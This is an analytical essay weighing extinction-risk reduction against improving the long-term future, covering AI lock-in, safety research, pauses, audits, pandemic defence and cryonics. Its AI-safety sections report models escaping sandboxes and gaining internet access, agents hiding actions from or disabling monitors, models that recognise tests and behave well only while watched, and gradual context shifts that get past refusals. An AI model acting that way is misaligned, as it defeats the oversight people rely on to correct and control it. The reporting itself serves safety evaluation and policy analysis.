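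In the original example, the other surviving futures have lost 99% of the value they could have had. If that loss is permanent, they are existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would also mean raising the chance of a near-best future. The rule leads to a different choice only when the other futures are fairly good. If they are worth 50, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point gains 0.55, and raising the chance of a near-best future by one point gains 0.45. Only the first gain counts under Maxipok, although the two are almost equally valuable.

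MacAskill makes a similar comparison using averages. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and the average surviving future is worth 10. Ending the risk gains 2 points, while making every surviving future the best feasible one, worth 100, gains 72, or 36 times as much. Raising the average from 10 to 12.5 would do as much good as ending the risk. He adds that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly run, so its future is likely to be worse than average. If such worlds are worth half as much as others, the 1.2 points in the example fall to 0.6.

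Another civilisation might also take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50% if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If either kind of successor would build a civilisation as good as ours, preventing extinction is only about a quarter as valuable, and the 1.2 points fall to 0.3. These probabilities are guesses, and the argument matters only on the impersonal view, because people now alive gain nothing from a successor species in 100 million years.

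### Whether influence lasts

Prehistoric people who tried to improve the twenty-first century would have wasted their time, and our efforts to improve the distant future may be just as useless. Preventing extinction seems to be an exception, because extinction is permanent. If this argument is right, trying to improve the futures in which humanity survives achieves little over the long term, however much is at stake.

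But someone who accepts the objection must also reconsider the long-term case for AI safety. If AI took over, it would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks we can't predict which civilisations will be better in the long run has no long-term reason to prefer ours to that one. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that this scepticism supports only a narrower rule of keeping some civilisation of human origin going, which would include one run by AI we built.

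The case for lasting influence relies on lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, whose work Forethought summarises, say that a feature of society becomes locked in at some date if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. They describe how AI could lock in a constitution. A dominant government trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government then puts the police and the army, by then mostly machines, under the system's authority, and stores copies of the system in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, officials or other AI systems reload the original and check that its successors still follow the constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way, if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

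MacAskill adds that, besides the deaths of rulers, other causes of past upheaval could disappear. People might design children and digital minds to share their values. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent. Conquest could end too, if the distances between stars make a star system easy to defend. Whoever claimed the stars first might then keep them. Claiming them could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, since launching small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way might take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

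A regime would not need all this technology at the start. It might be secure for only ten years, but use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how reliable each extension is. If each term is twice as long as the last, 27 terms cover more than a billion years. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each term has about a 6% chance of lasting that long. If its chance of surviving each term is 50%, its chance of lasting that long is less than one in 100 million.

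There are good reasons to doubt that any regime could be so reliable. An AI system that governs must keep learning, and what it learns could change how it interprets its goals. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that even fixed values can change in meaning as the concepts behind them change. For example, a constitution that protects "persons" would mean something different if the AI enforcing it began to count copied minds as persons. Consulting the original system might not settle the question, because that system never faced it. *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its writer's own earlier argument that this century could shape life for billions of years.

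No human institution has lasted even 100,000 years, so we can't use history to estimate how likely lock-in is. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. His estimate depends heavily on advanced AI arriving soon. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three.

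Improving the future is less valuable if the improvement might not last, but it still has some value. In the original example, raising the chance of a near-best future by 1.2 percentage points was worth as much as ending extinction risk. If the improvement had only a 10% chance of lasting, the rise would need to be about 12 percentage points.

### Putting suffering first

Some people would put preventing s-risks ahead of both survival and better futures, because the suffering at stake can be large enough to outweigh everything else, even at a low probability. Suppose the original example also includes a 1% chance of a future worth −1,000. That subtracts 10 points, cancelling all the expected value of the other futures. Lowering its probability from 1% to 0.9% would gain one point, nearly as much as ending extinction risk altogether. This result depends on the illustrative value of −1,000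 and on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering.

Supporters also argue that the worst outcomes are easier to avoid than the best ones are to reach. A near-best future requires people to get many things right, whereas a safety team could try to rule out a few terrible failures, such as AI systems that carry out threats to torture. Supporters think people neglect this work partly because it is unpleasant to think about, and because people more readily support protecting their own families from extinction than protecting strange minds that don't exist yet.

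MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority, but is far from certain. He gives suffering only moderately more weight than happiness, and expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. He also thinks actions that reliably reduce s-risks are hard to find, and notes that many people who work on these risks have come to feel clueless about what would help.

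That difficulty is a stronger objection than his expectation about how often bad outcomes occur, because a rare bad outcome can still make up most of the total. But the difficulty also applies to his priority. Legal rights for digital minds, for instance, might prevent enormous suffering or leave humans with almost no power, and nobody knows which effect would be greater.

### Ranking the options

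A common way to compare causes starts with scale, or how much good solving the whole problem would do. The next step is to estimate tractability, the share of the problem that a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year but only a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion. The table applies this method to the original example, with made-up figures for spending and progress.

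| | Ending extinction risk | Securing a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from solving it completely | 1.1 points | 80 points |
| Present spending | $1 billion a year | $10 million a year |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 10% | 0.01% |
| Gain per extra $1 million | 0.0001 points | 0.0008 points |

On these figures, money spent on achieving a near-best future does about seven times as much good as money spent on preventing extinction. If doubling the spending on a near-best future would solve only 0.001% of that problem, preventing extinction is slightly better. Nobody has measured either share, so the ranking depends on the number people know least about. MacAskill regards tractability as the best argument against his position, and claims only that the two causes are of broadly similar priority.

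Neglectedness is easier to judge. Bentham's Bulldog, who works for Forethought, estimates that about ten people are specifically trying to secure a near-best long-term future. People already want to avoid dying, so governments are likely to spend more on survival if the danger becomes obvious. But the estimate of ten leaves out people who defend democracy or campaign against factory farming, whose work may also improve the long-term future.

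Tractability depends partly on political agreement. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values should govern it. They might still agree to delay irreversible decisions, for example by giving treaties expiry dates or temporarily banning claims to other star systems. MacAskill's goal is "viatopia", his term for a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and society can still work out what future to aim for. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he suggests that short periods of reflection could lead to longer ones, just as holding power briefly can lead to holding it for longer.

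Personal fit can outweigh a moderate difference between causes. For example, a virologist might be ten times as useful working on pandemics as on the rights of digital minds, which would outweigh the sevenfold advantage in the table. Fit matters less for donors, because they can pay someone with the right skills.

A large foundation should usually spread its money across fields, because it can fully fund the best projects in any one of them. The woman of 70 has only $10,000 to give, which is too little to do that, so if she fully trusted one ranking she should give it all to the top project. She might still divide it because she is unsure which moral view is right. She could, for example, give half to malaria treatment, which has a well-established benefit to living people, and half to preventing engineered pandemics, which serves both present and future people. A strict calculation of expected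 value would probably favor giving everything to one project, but splitting the money prevents one very uncertain estimate of the number of future lives from determining where all of it goes.

### When one priority harms another

Shelters stocked for a global disaster would make human survival more likely. But the survivors might rebuild with crueller values or fiercer arms races than we have now, so someone whose priority is preventing suffering could oppose building shelters. Making advanced AI controllable is less divisive, because an AI system indifferent to human welfare could cause both extinction and suffering. It could still make the future worse if tyrants control the AI.

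*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a clear example of a conflict between survival and freedom. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. The paper divides the effect of any such measure into two parts:

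change in expected value = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × previous value of survival) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in the value of survival)

If survival was previously worth 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100, or 1, to expected value and subtracts 1 × 5, or 5, for a net loss of 4. It is still the better choice under maxipok, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

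The answer changes if the extinction risk is above 5% or the chance that the authoritarian control would be permanent is below 20%. Someone who counts only present people should support the government only if it would make those people's lives less than 1% worse. Even maxipok would rule out the plan if the government had more than a 1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. A chance that high seems quite possible for a government strong enough to stop every terrorist group on Earth.

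Governments should therefore first try measures that reduce the danger without concentrating power, such as faster vaccines and better detection of new pathogens. If those aren't enough, they could give a world authority a ten-year mandate that ends unless member states renew it. The time limit would protect member states only if they kept enough independent power to refuse renewal, because an authority that controlled every army could use its first ten years to guarantee its own renewal.

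## Tracing how an action today could change future lives

A donor who has chosen a goal still has to find a project that would help achieve it. A theory of change is a stated chain of causes from an action to the outcome someone hopes it will produce. The action produces an output, such as a report or a tool, that leads people to behave differently. Their behaviour changes a risk or the quality of the future, so lives last longer or go better.

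### Writing the chain and testing it

The causal chain from malaria nets to saved lives is unusually well tested. A charity hands out nets, families sleep under them, fewer mosquitoes bite, and fewer children die. Researchers can visit homes to see whether people use the nets, and randomised trials have directly measured the effect on deaths.

Nobody can run a trial like that for extinction. The later links have to rest partly on argument, so it is important to test the earlier ones properly and to write down in advance what would count as failure. The table shows what would count as failure for a fund that pays for early detection of new pathogens.

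| Link | Evidence that it holds | Sign that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| The money pays for a laboratory that looks for new pathogens in sewage | The laboratory publishes regular results | Someone else would have paid for the same laboratory |
| Health officials act on its alarms | They investigate practice alarms within days | They wait for patients to reach hospital |
| Outbreaks stay smaller | Natural outbreaks end sooner in cities with the programme | Other cities do just as well |
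| Fewer people die, and extinction becomes less likely | Natural outbreaks kill fewer people, and the method also detects unfamiliar pathogens | The method misses the pathogens most likely to cause extinction |

### Multiplying the links

Suppose a donor pays for a tool that detects when AI agents are deceiving their supervisors. To prevent a catastrophe, the tool has to work in tests, a leading company has to adopt it, and its competitors have to adopt it too. It must then keep working on much more capable systems, and the companies must stop when it raises an alarm. If each of these five things has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

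One weak link can matter more than the size of the benefit. If the companies have only a 1% chance of stopping when the alarm goes off, the overall chance of success falls to about 0.06%. The project would then be worth a fifth as much as the original, even if its benefit were ten times as large. Raising the 1% to 10% would make success ten times as likely, whereas making one of the other links certain would only double the chance.

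Multiplying the links' separate probabilities can also make a project look less promising than it is, if the same unknown affects every link. Suppose we think companies are equally likely to take the danger seriously or not. If they do, each link has a 90% chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each link considered separately then has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives about 3%, but the chance that all five hold is actually about 30%. This is because once the first link has held, the companies probably do take the danger seriously, so each later link has a better than 50% chance.

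Suppose the woman of 70 gives her $10,000 to the prevention fund, which needs $100 million for a programme that would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points if all five links held. If the chance of that is 3%, her share reduces the risk by an average of about one in 3.2 billion. On the earlier figures, giving the money to a malaria charity does as much good for present people as a reduction of one in 3 billion, so the two gifts are almost equal for them. If one link has a 5% chance of holding instead of 50%, the fund does a tenth as much good. Malaria treatment is then clearly better for present people, but the fund is still slightly better if future people count, even if existential risk stays at 20% a century.

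### Technical AI safety research

Researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research develop ways to understand, test and control AI systems. They hope that companies will use these methods and that the methods will still work on far more capable AI.

There is good evidence that research can find real faults. In October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, so the claim that the research had led to safer systems still depended on the company's word.

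The weakest link is from present systems to superintelligence. Current tests already miss some dangerous behaviour. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November research paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first but comply after the user has gradually changed the context. Testers can address this with longer conversations, but they will have much more trouble with a system that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over.

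Researchers could test this link by developing a method on one generation of models and then trying it, unchanged, on the next. If it fails more often with each generation, there is little reason to expect it to work on a superintelligence. In October, OpenAI described a related exercise in which it tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including some where agents evaded or disabled the monitors. Such tests provide useful evidence about how well the monitors handle tricks that people already know.

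### Slowing AI development

People who want AI companies to slow down hope that if one company does, others will follow, and that researchers will use the extra time to lower transition risk. An employees' letter in July and Amodei's essay in September both called for slower development. OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, but probably not because of these calls.

In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Amodei's essay can't have caused these changes, because he published it in September. That month, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models.

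The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

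This is the best evidence from 2026 that a pause can produce safety work as well as delay. But the August pause did not prevent the September escape, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart. A company also has commercial reasons to stop and make repairs after a security failure, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence that it would slow down for a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

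Anthropic's 14-day wait before it reuses a new model in research is a small change in conduct. METR found that the company's pace had about doubled, so Anthropic would have to slow down by about half just to return to its old pace. Most of the speed-up came before Amodei's essay, so the finding doesn't show that he broke a promise.

The step most likely to fail is getting competitors to slow down as well. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries might prefer a slower race but each is tempted to speed up while the other waits. If they deal with each other repeatedly, each can respond to a breach by speeding up too, which makes cooperation easier to maintain. But they must notice breaches quickly, because during an intelligence explosion even a month of undetected cheating could produce a large lead.

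Forethought expects espionage to expose most cheating, and thinks leaders in the United States and China would dislike an economy that doubled every six months because it could threaten their own positions. It also suggests that the United States could promise to share power and benefits if China agrees to let it go first. A guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it, since the last 20% adds little. But it would be hard to give China a reason to believe the promise would hold once the United States had superintelligence. Governments can also count power stations and chip factories much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm.

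The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced in September that they would hold a dialogue about its risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American account, in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), added that the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

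After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

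None of these understandings limits how fast either country develops AI. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead (both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, which would be a large benefit that doesn't depend on slowing AI.

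### Law and outside audit

Laws and audits are meant to make companies take precautions they would otherwise skip, but American policy in 2026 relied on companies volunteering. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

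Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. The accord is not legally enforceable, although its text allows for the measures to become law later.

For its first two months, the accord was a promise without dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on dates on 3 December. They are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then.

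These dates make the early links easy to check. Microsoft also offers a rough comparison, because its chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Microsoft makes the same changes by February, signing may have made little difference, though Microsoft could also be copying the companies that signed.

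Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they assess.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access too, but on 16 November the company signed narrower agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before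 any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The restrictions matter because evaluators often don't know what to ask about. An employee can tell them about a worrying test result that isn't in any of the documents they requested.

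The weakest link is between an auditor's finding and a company's decision. The accord gives auditors no power to stop a release, and a company that dislikes its auditor can choose another. A binding law could help if the penalties were large enough. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company could gain $50 million by skipping a test and had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million for skipping the test to lose money on average.

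A strong federal law looks unlikely soon. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but her call alone is far from majority support.

The table compares the year's main promises with what people had done by early December. The last column gives a change that would be much stronger evidence.

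| Promise | Observed conduct | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will pause until its safeguards are better | It stopped for 11 days, made repairs and restarted | It stops for a danger that has not yet caused an incident |
| Outside evaluators will have employee-like access | Anthropic has begun with METR, and OpenAI gives narrower access | A company delays a release because an evaluator objects |
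| Signatories of the accord will accept audits and board oversight | They have agreed on dates | An auditor publishes a criticism and the company changes its practice |
| The US and China will report serious AI incidents to each other | They have agreed to set up a channel | One of them uses it to report an incident of its own |
| Humans will be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent has described the understanding | Both governments publish the rule and a way to check it |

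### Pandemic defence

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Many large providers already do this, so the industry partly follows the advice to screen orders. But when the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues tested the screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 providers sent them.

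The biggest weakness is incomplete coverage. Even if nine in ten DNA providers screen perfectly, a determined attacker can keep trying until he finds the tenth. Raising coverage from 90% to 100% may therefore reduce the danger much more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Full coverage probably requires every country with a DNA industry to make screening a legal duty, since a provider that screens voluntarily bears a cost that its competitors avoid.

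Safeguards in biological AI models have a similar weakness. The Arc Institute trained its Evo 2 model on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. As a result, the model performed very badly when asked to generate human viruses. Nielsen thinks people could quickly undo this safeguard with further training, because the institute released the model openly. He cites a finding by Esvelt's group that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The developers' decision to leave out these viruses may therefore have reduced the risk very little.

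Early detection helps even if some attackers aren't stopped. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised 15 days sooner comes when only one thirty-second as many people are infected. The weakest step is the government response. The World Health Organization declared Covid an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many Western governments waited until March to take strong measures. At the same doubling rate, a six-week delay would multiply early infections by about 16,000, far outweighing the 32-fold reduction from the earlier alarm.

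Nielsen also suggests making buildings safer against pathogens, much as they have been made safer against fire. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, alarms and building codes. People accepted that matches would stay dangerous and changed their surroundings instead. Cleaner indoor air would work even against pathogens that nobody has identified. It would also reduce ordinary respiratory disease, so researchers could measure part of the benefit without waiting for a catastrophe. However, it is difficult to get people to pay for protection before a catastrophe happens. Nielsen notes that space in a high-containment laboratory costs at most a small multiple of what San Francisco property does, so protection on that scale is expensive but not absurd.

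### Keeping power dispersed and decisions reversible

Forethought proposes several ways to stop a small group from using AI to take permanent control. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and could limit even their own executives' access to the most dangerous capabilities. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. Outsiders can already test some of these safeguards, for example by asking a model to help with a simulated coup. It is much harder to rule out a hidden loyalty that someone has deliberately trained into a system.

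The understanding on military AI also matters here. A rule that keeps many people involved in military decisions would preserve some of the protection that soldiers' ability to disobey provides, but a rule that requires only one person would not, because that person could be the dictator.

Forethought's best evidence for making decisions reversible is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and put those into effect four years after that. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. So expiry dates can change what governments will agree to, and they could do the same for rules on AI rights, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

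Intelsat could not force its members to stay, but a project that controlled superintelligence might be able to. The least certain step, as with a world authority on a ten-year mandate, is whether people with that much power would give it up. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, but the United States never adopted the idea. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan now control important parts of the chip supply chain, which gives them some power to insist on an expiry date, but they could lose that power once AI can build its own factories.

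This route has the least evidence behind it. Forethought warns that many of its own proposals may be misguided or harmful, and says further research is often the most important next step.

### How interventions backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could move work to less careful countries. It could also exempt military projects, so that the research continued in secret with fewer outside checks. If companies kept buying chips while they were barred from training larger models, capabilities could jump when the pause ended. For example, if the supply of computing power doubled every year, the first new model after a two-year pause could use four times as much as the last one, and researchers would have no intermediate systems to learn from. A pause that came too early might also exhaust the public's patience before the dangerous period began.

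Safety research can speed up AI development. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings. This training makes the models less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people, which brought in money for larger models. Suppose a new method lowers transition risk by a tenth but brings superintelligence forward by a year. If other research would have lowered the risk by the same amount during that year, the method's only benefit is one year less of ambient risk. A donor can ask whether a project mainly helps people detect danger or makes a product more valuable, although many projects do both.

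Other work is useful but would have happened anyway. If a donor pays someone to find a security flaw that a company would have found itself a month later, the donation buys a month of protection, which could be worth a lot during an intelligence explosion and very little during a quiet year. Similarly, a safety researcher who takes a job at a large laboratory adds only the difference between her work and that of whoever would otherwise have been hired.

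Some measures reduce one risk while increasing another. A country with a large lead in AI can slow down at the critical moment without being overtaken, but Forethought warns that a single dominant project also makes autocracy more likely. If such a project cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 7% but raised the chance of a permanent tyranny from 2% to 6%, the total chance of existential catastrophe would rise from 12% to 13%. Forethought prefers that several companies or democratic countries share the lead, which would reduce the danger of tyranny but make it harder for everyone to slow down together.

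## Estimating the chance that a preserved person is revived

A preserved person's chance of revival depends on much more than whether civilisation survives. Published estimates of her chances range from 0.04% to 77%.

### What each method preserves

Preservation aims to keep the connectome, the complete map of connections between brain cells, together with the molecules that determine how each connection works. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that long-term memory and personality depend on this structure and not on continuous activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personality largely intact. Short-term memory probably does need activity, so a revived person might not remember her last moments.

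Cryonics organisations usually replace the blood with antifreeze, which stops ice from forming, then cool the body or head to −196°C in liquid nitrogen. If enough antifreeze reaches the tissue, the water in it hardens into a glass instead of forming crystals that tear cells apart. Song and Dever's rule of thumb is that 48 days at that temperature allow as much chemical change as one second at body temperature. By that rule, 150 years of storage would do about as much damage as 19 minutes at body temperature. The actual damage would probably be less, because molecules can hardly move in a glass.

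Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Song helped to develop, starts with glutaraldehyde, a fixative that bonds proteins together within minutes, followed by antifreeze and cooling. A laboratory can also use fixative alone and store the brain in preservative liquid, as brain banks have done with tens of thousands of brains. McKenzie and colleagues compare the three methods.

| Method | Best evidence for it | Main drawbacks |
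|---|---|---|
| Antifreeze and cold | Thin slices of rat brain looked almost the same as untreated tissue | Nobody has shown that fine structure survives throughout a whole mammalian brain, and antifreeze is toxic |
| Fixative, then antifreeze and cold | The connectome of a whole pig brain stayed intact | Nobody had shown this in a human brain by 2024, and nobody can undo the chemical bonds |
| Fixative and liquid storage | Brain cells keep their shape for decades | Molecules slowly change, some fats may drift away, and fixative can reach the centre too late |

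Antifreeze alone leaves molecules closest to their natural state, so it may suit someone who hopes that doctors will one day rewarm and repair her own brain. Fixative kills the cells by any current test, so it makes more sense for someone who would accept an emulation, or who expects future machines to rebuild tissue molecule by molecule. Fixative followed by cold has the best evidence for preserving the brain's structure.

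### How delay after death does damage

Once the heart stops, brain cells run out of oxygen and blood begins to clot. The longer a team waits, the less of the brain its chemicals reach. In the 1980s, the cryonics researchers Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf tested different delays in cats. After half an hour the brains often looked well preserved under a light microscope, but an electron microscope showed extensive damage to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

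Song later found that the delay could be no longer than 12 minutes in rats and mice, even when she gave them a blood thinner beforehand. After longer delays, ruined patches lay beside perfectly preserved ones. When her team first tried the procedure on a pig, the surgery took 22 minutes and whole sections of the brain got no fixative. With practice the team cut this to between four and seven minutes, and the later images looked good.

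McKenzie and colleagues are more hopeful about cases where preservation is delayed. They think the important structure decays over hours to days, that chilling the brain slows the decay, and that future scientists might work out the structure's original form from what remains. Nobody knows whether enough remains six hours after death. Song's company has a commercial interest in the stricter standard. But nobody has reconstructed a badly decayed connectome and checked the result, so anyone planning now should assume that a long delay could destroy most of their chance of revival.

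Fixing a whole human brain by immersing it in fixative can take weeks or months. The depth the fixative reaches grows with the square root of time, so going twice as deep takes four times as long. Tissue deep in the brain decays while the fixative spreads, though refrigeration slows this.

The law also makes a fast start difficult. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, know of no country that lets a team begin before the heart has stopped. Song's approach is to preserve terminally ill people who use Oregon's assisted-dying law, with the team waiting beside them. This also avoids a long final decline, which can destroy much of the brain before legal death. But it excludes people who die suddenly, and people with dementia may lose much of what they hoped to preserve long before they are close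 enough to death to qualify.

Many doctors would accept measures that help preservation. In a survey of 334 American doctors, Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors found that 71% would allow a blood thinner for a dying patient who wants preservation. For patients who have chosen assisted dying and are already unconscious, 44% thought it should be legal to start preservation before the heart stops, and 29% disagreed.

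### Providers and prices

Alcor, in Arizona, is the largest of the three main cryonics organisations. Its 2016 price list, quoted by the blogger niplav in *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*, set minimum prices of $200,000 for preserving a whole body and $80,000 for the head alone. Most people outside the United States and Canada paid $10,000 more, and an ordinary adult member also paid $525 a year. Many members cover the preservation fee with life insurance.

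Other providers have charged much less. In the early 2020s the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charged people who lived nearby about $30,000. Oregon Cryonics charged about $28,000 for a procedure similar to aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, and $1,000 for storage in fixative. The cheapest option, with a local specialist doing the fixation, came to perhaps $3,000–10,000, about the price of an American funeral. These prices may have changed since.

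### What has to go right

Revival requires five things:

- A team preserves her brain well enough to keep her memories and personality.
- Her provider stores it safely for as long as necessary.
- Civilisation avoids an existential catastrophe in the meantime.
- Someone develops a way to repair her brain or emulate it.
- People who have that technology choose to use it on her.

Storage has the longest record. According to *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, the oldest provider has operated continuously for 53 years. A provider with a 5% chance of failing each year would have only about a 7% chance of lasting that long, so the true rate for this provider is probably lower. But the chance would be 77% at 0.5% a year and 95% at 0.1%, and one provider's history is too little evidence to distinguish between those two rates. Looking only at the oldest provider also biases the estimate,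 because it leaves out those that failed, such as the Cryonics Society of California, which failed within a few years.

No past cases show whether people would be willing to revive a preserved person. Alcor's agreement commits it to attempt revival when it judges this to be in the member's best interests, and members can attach their own wishes. Only a few hundred people are preserved, so a rich society could probably afford to revive them, but it might forbid revival or have no interest in them.

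### Published estimates

Kaufman (2011), in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, lists 31 ways cryonics could fail, from mistakes in the paperwork to a ban on running people in simulation. He guesses the chance of each failure if none of the earlier ones has happened, such as the chance that his provider goes out of business in a society that has not collapsed. His guesses gave a 0.2% chance of success, according to a list of estimates that niplav reproduces. The table shows some of the other estimates.

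| Source | Estimated chance of revival |
|---|---|
| Steven Harris, 1989 | 0.2–15% |
| R. Mike Perry, in the same article | 13–77% |
| Robin Hanson, 2009 | About 6% |
| Mike Darwin, 2011 | Below 10% |
| Readers of the forum LessWrong, 2012 | 18% on average |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, for someone who dies today | 2% |

Ralph Merkle's estimate of more than 85% looks much higher than these, but he assumes good preservation, working molecular machines and no dystopia, and most of the doubt is about those assumptions. Metaculus users also gave a 16% chance that someone will revive a human by 2050 after at least a year in cryonic storage. That is compatible with their 2% estimate, because one success in the 2040s with a better method would be enough, and it might not help people preserved by today's methods.

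The economist Robin Hanson's estimate is 30 times Kaufman's, and the difference could determine whether someone signs up. Kaufman would pay $10,000 a year if success were certain and expected to pay about $300 a year, so he wanted at least a 3% chance. Hanson considered someone who earns $50,000 a year and values each year of life at twice that. He discounted the years after revival by 2% a year and halved their value because the person might only half identify with whoever wakes. On these assumptions, a 5% chance of revival is worth $125,000, and Alcor's $80,000 option is worth buying if the chance is above 3.2%.

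### Why multiplying guesses can mislead

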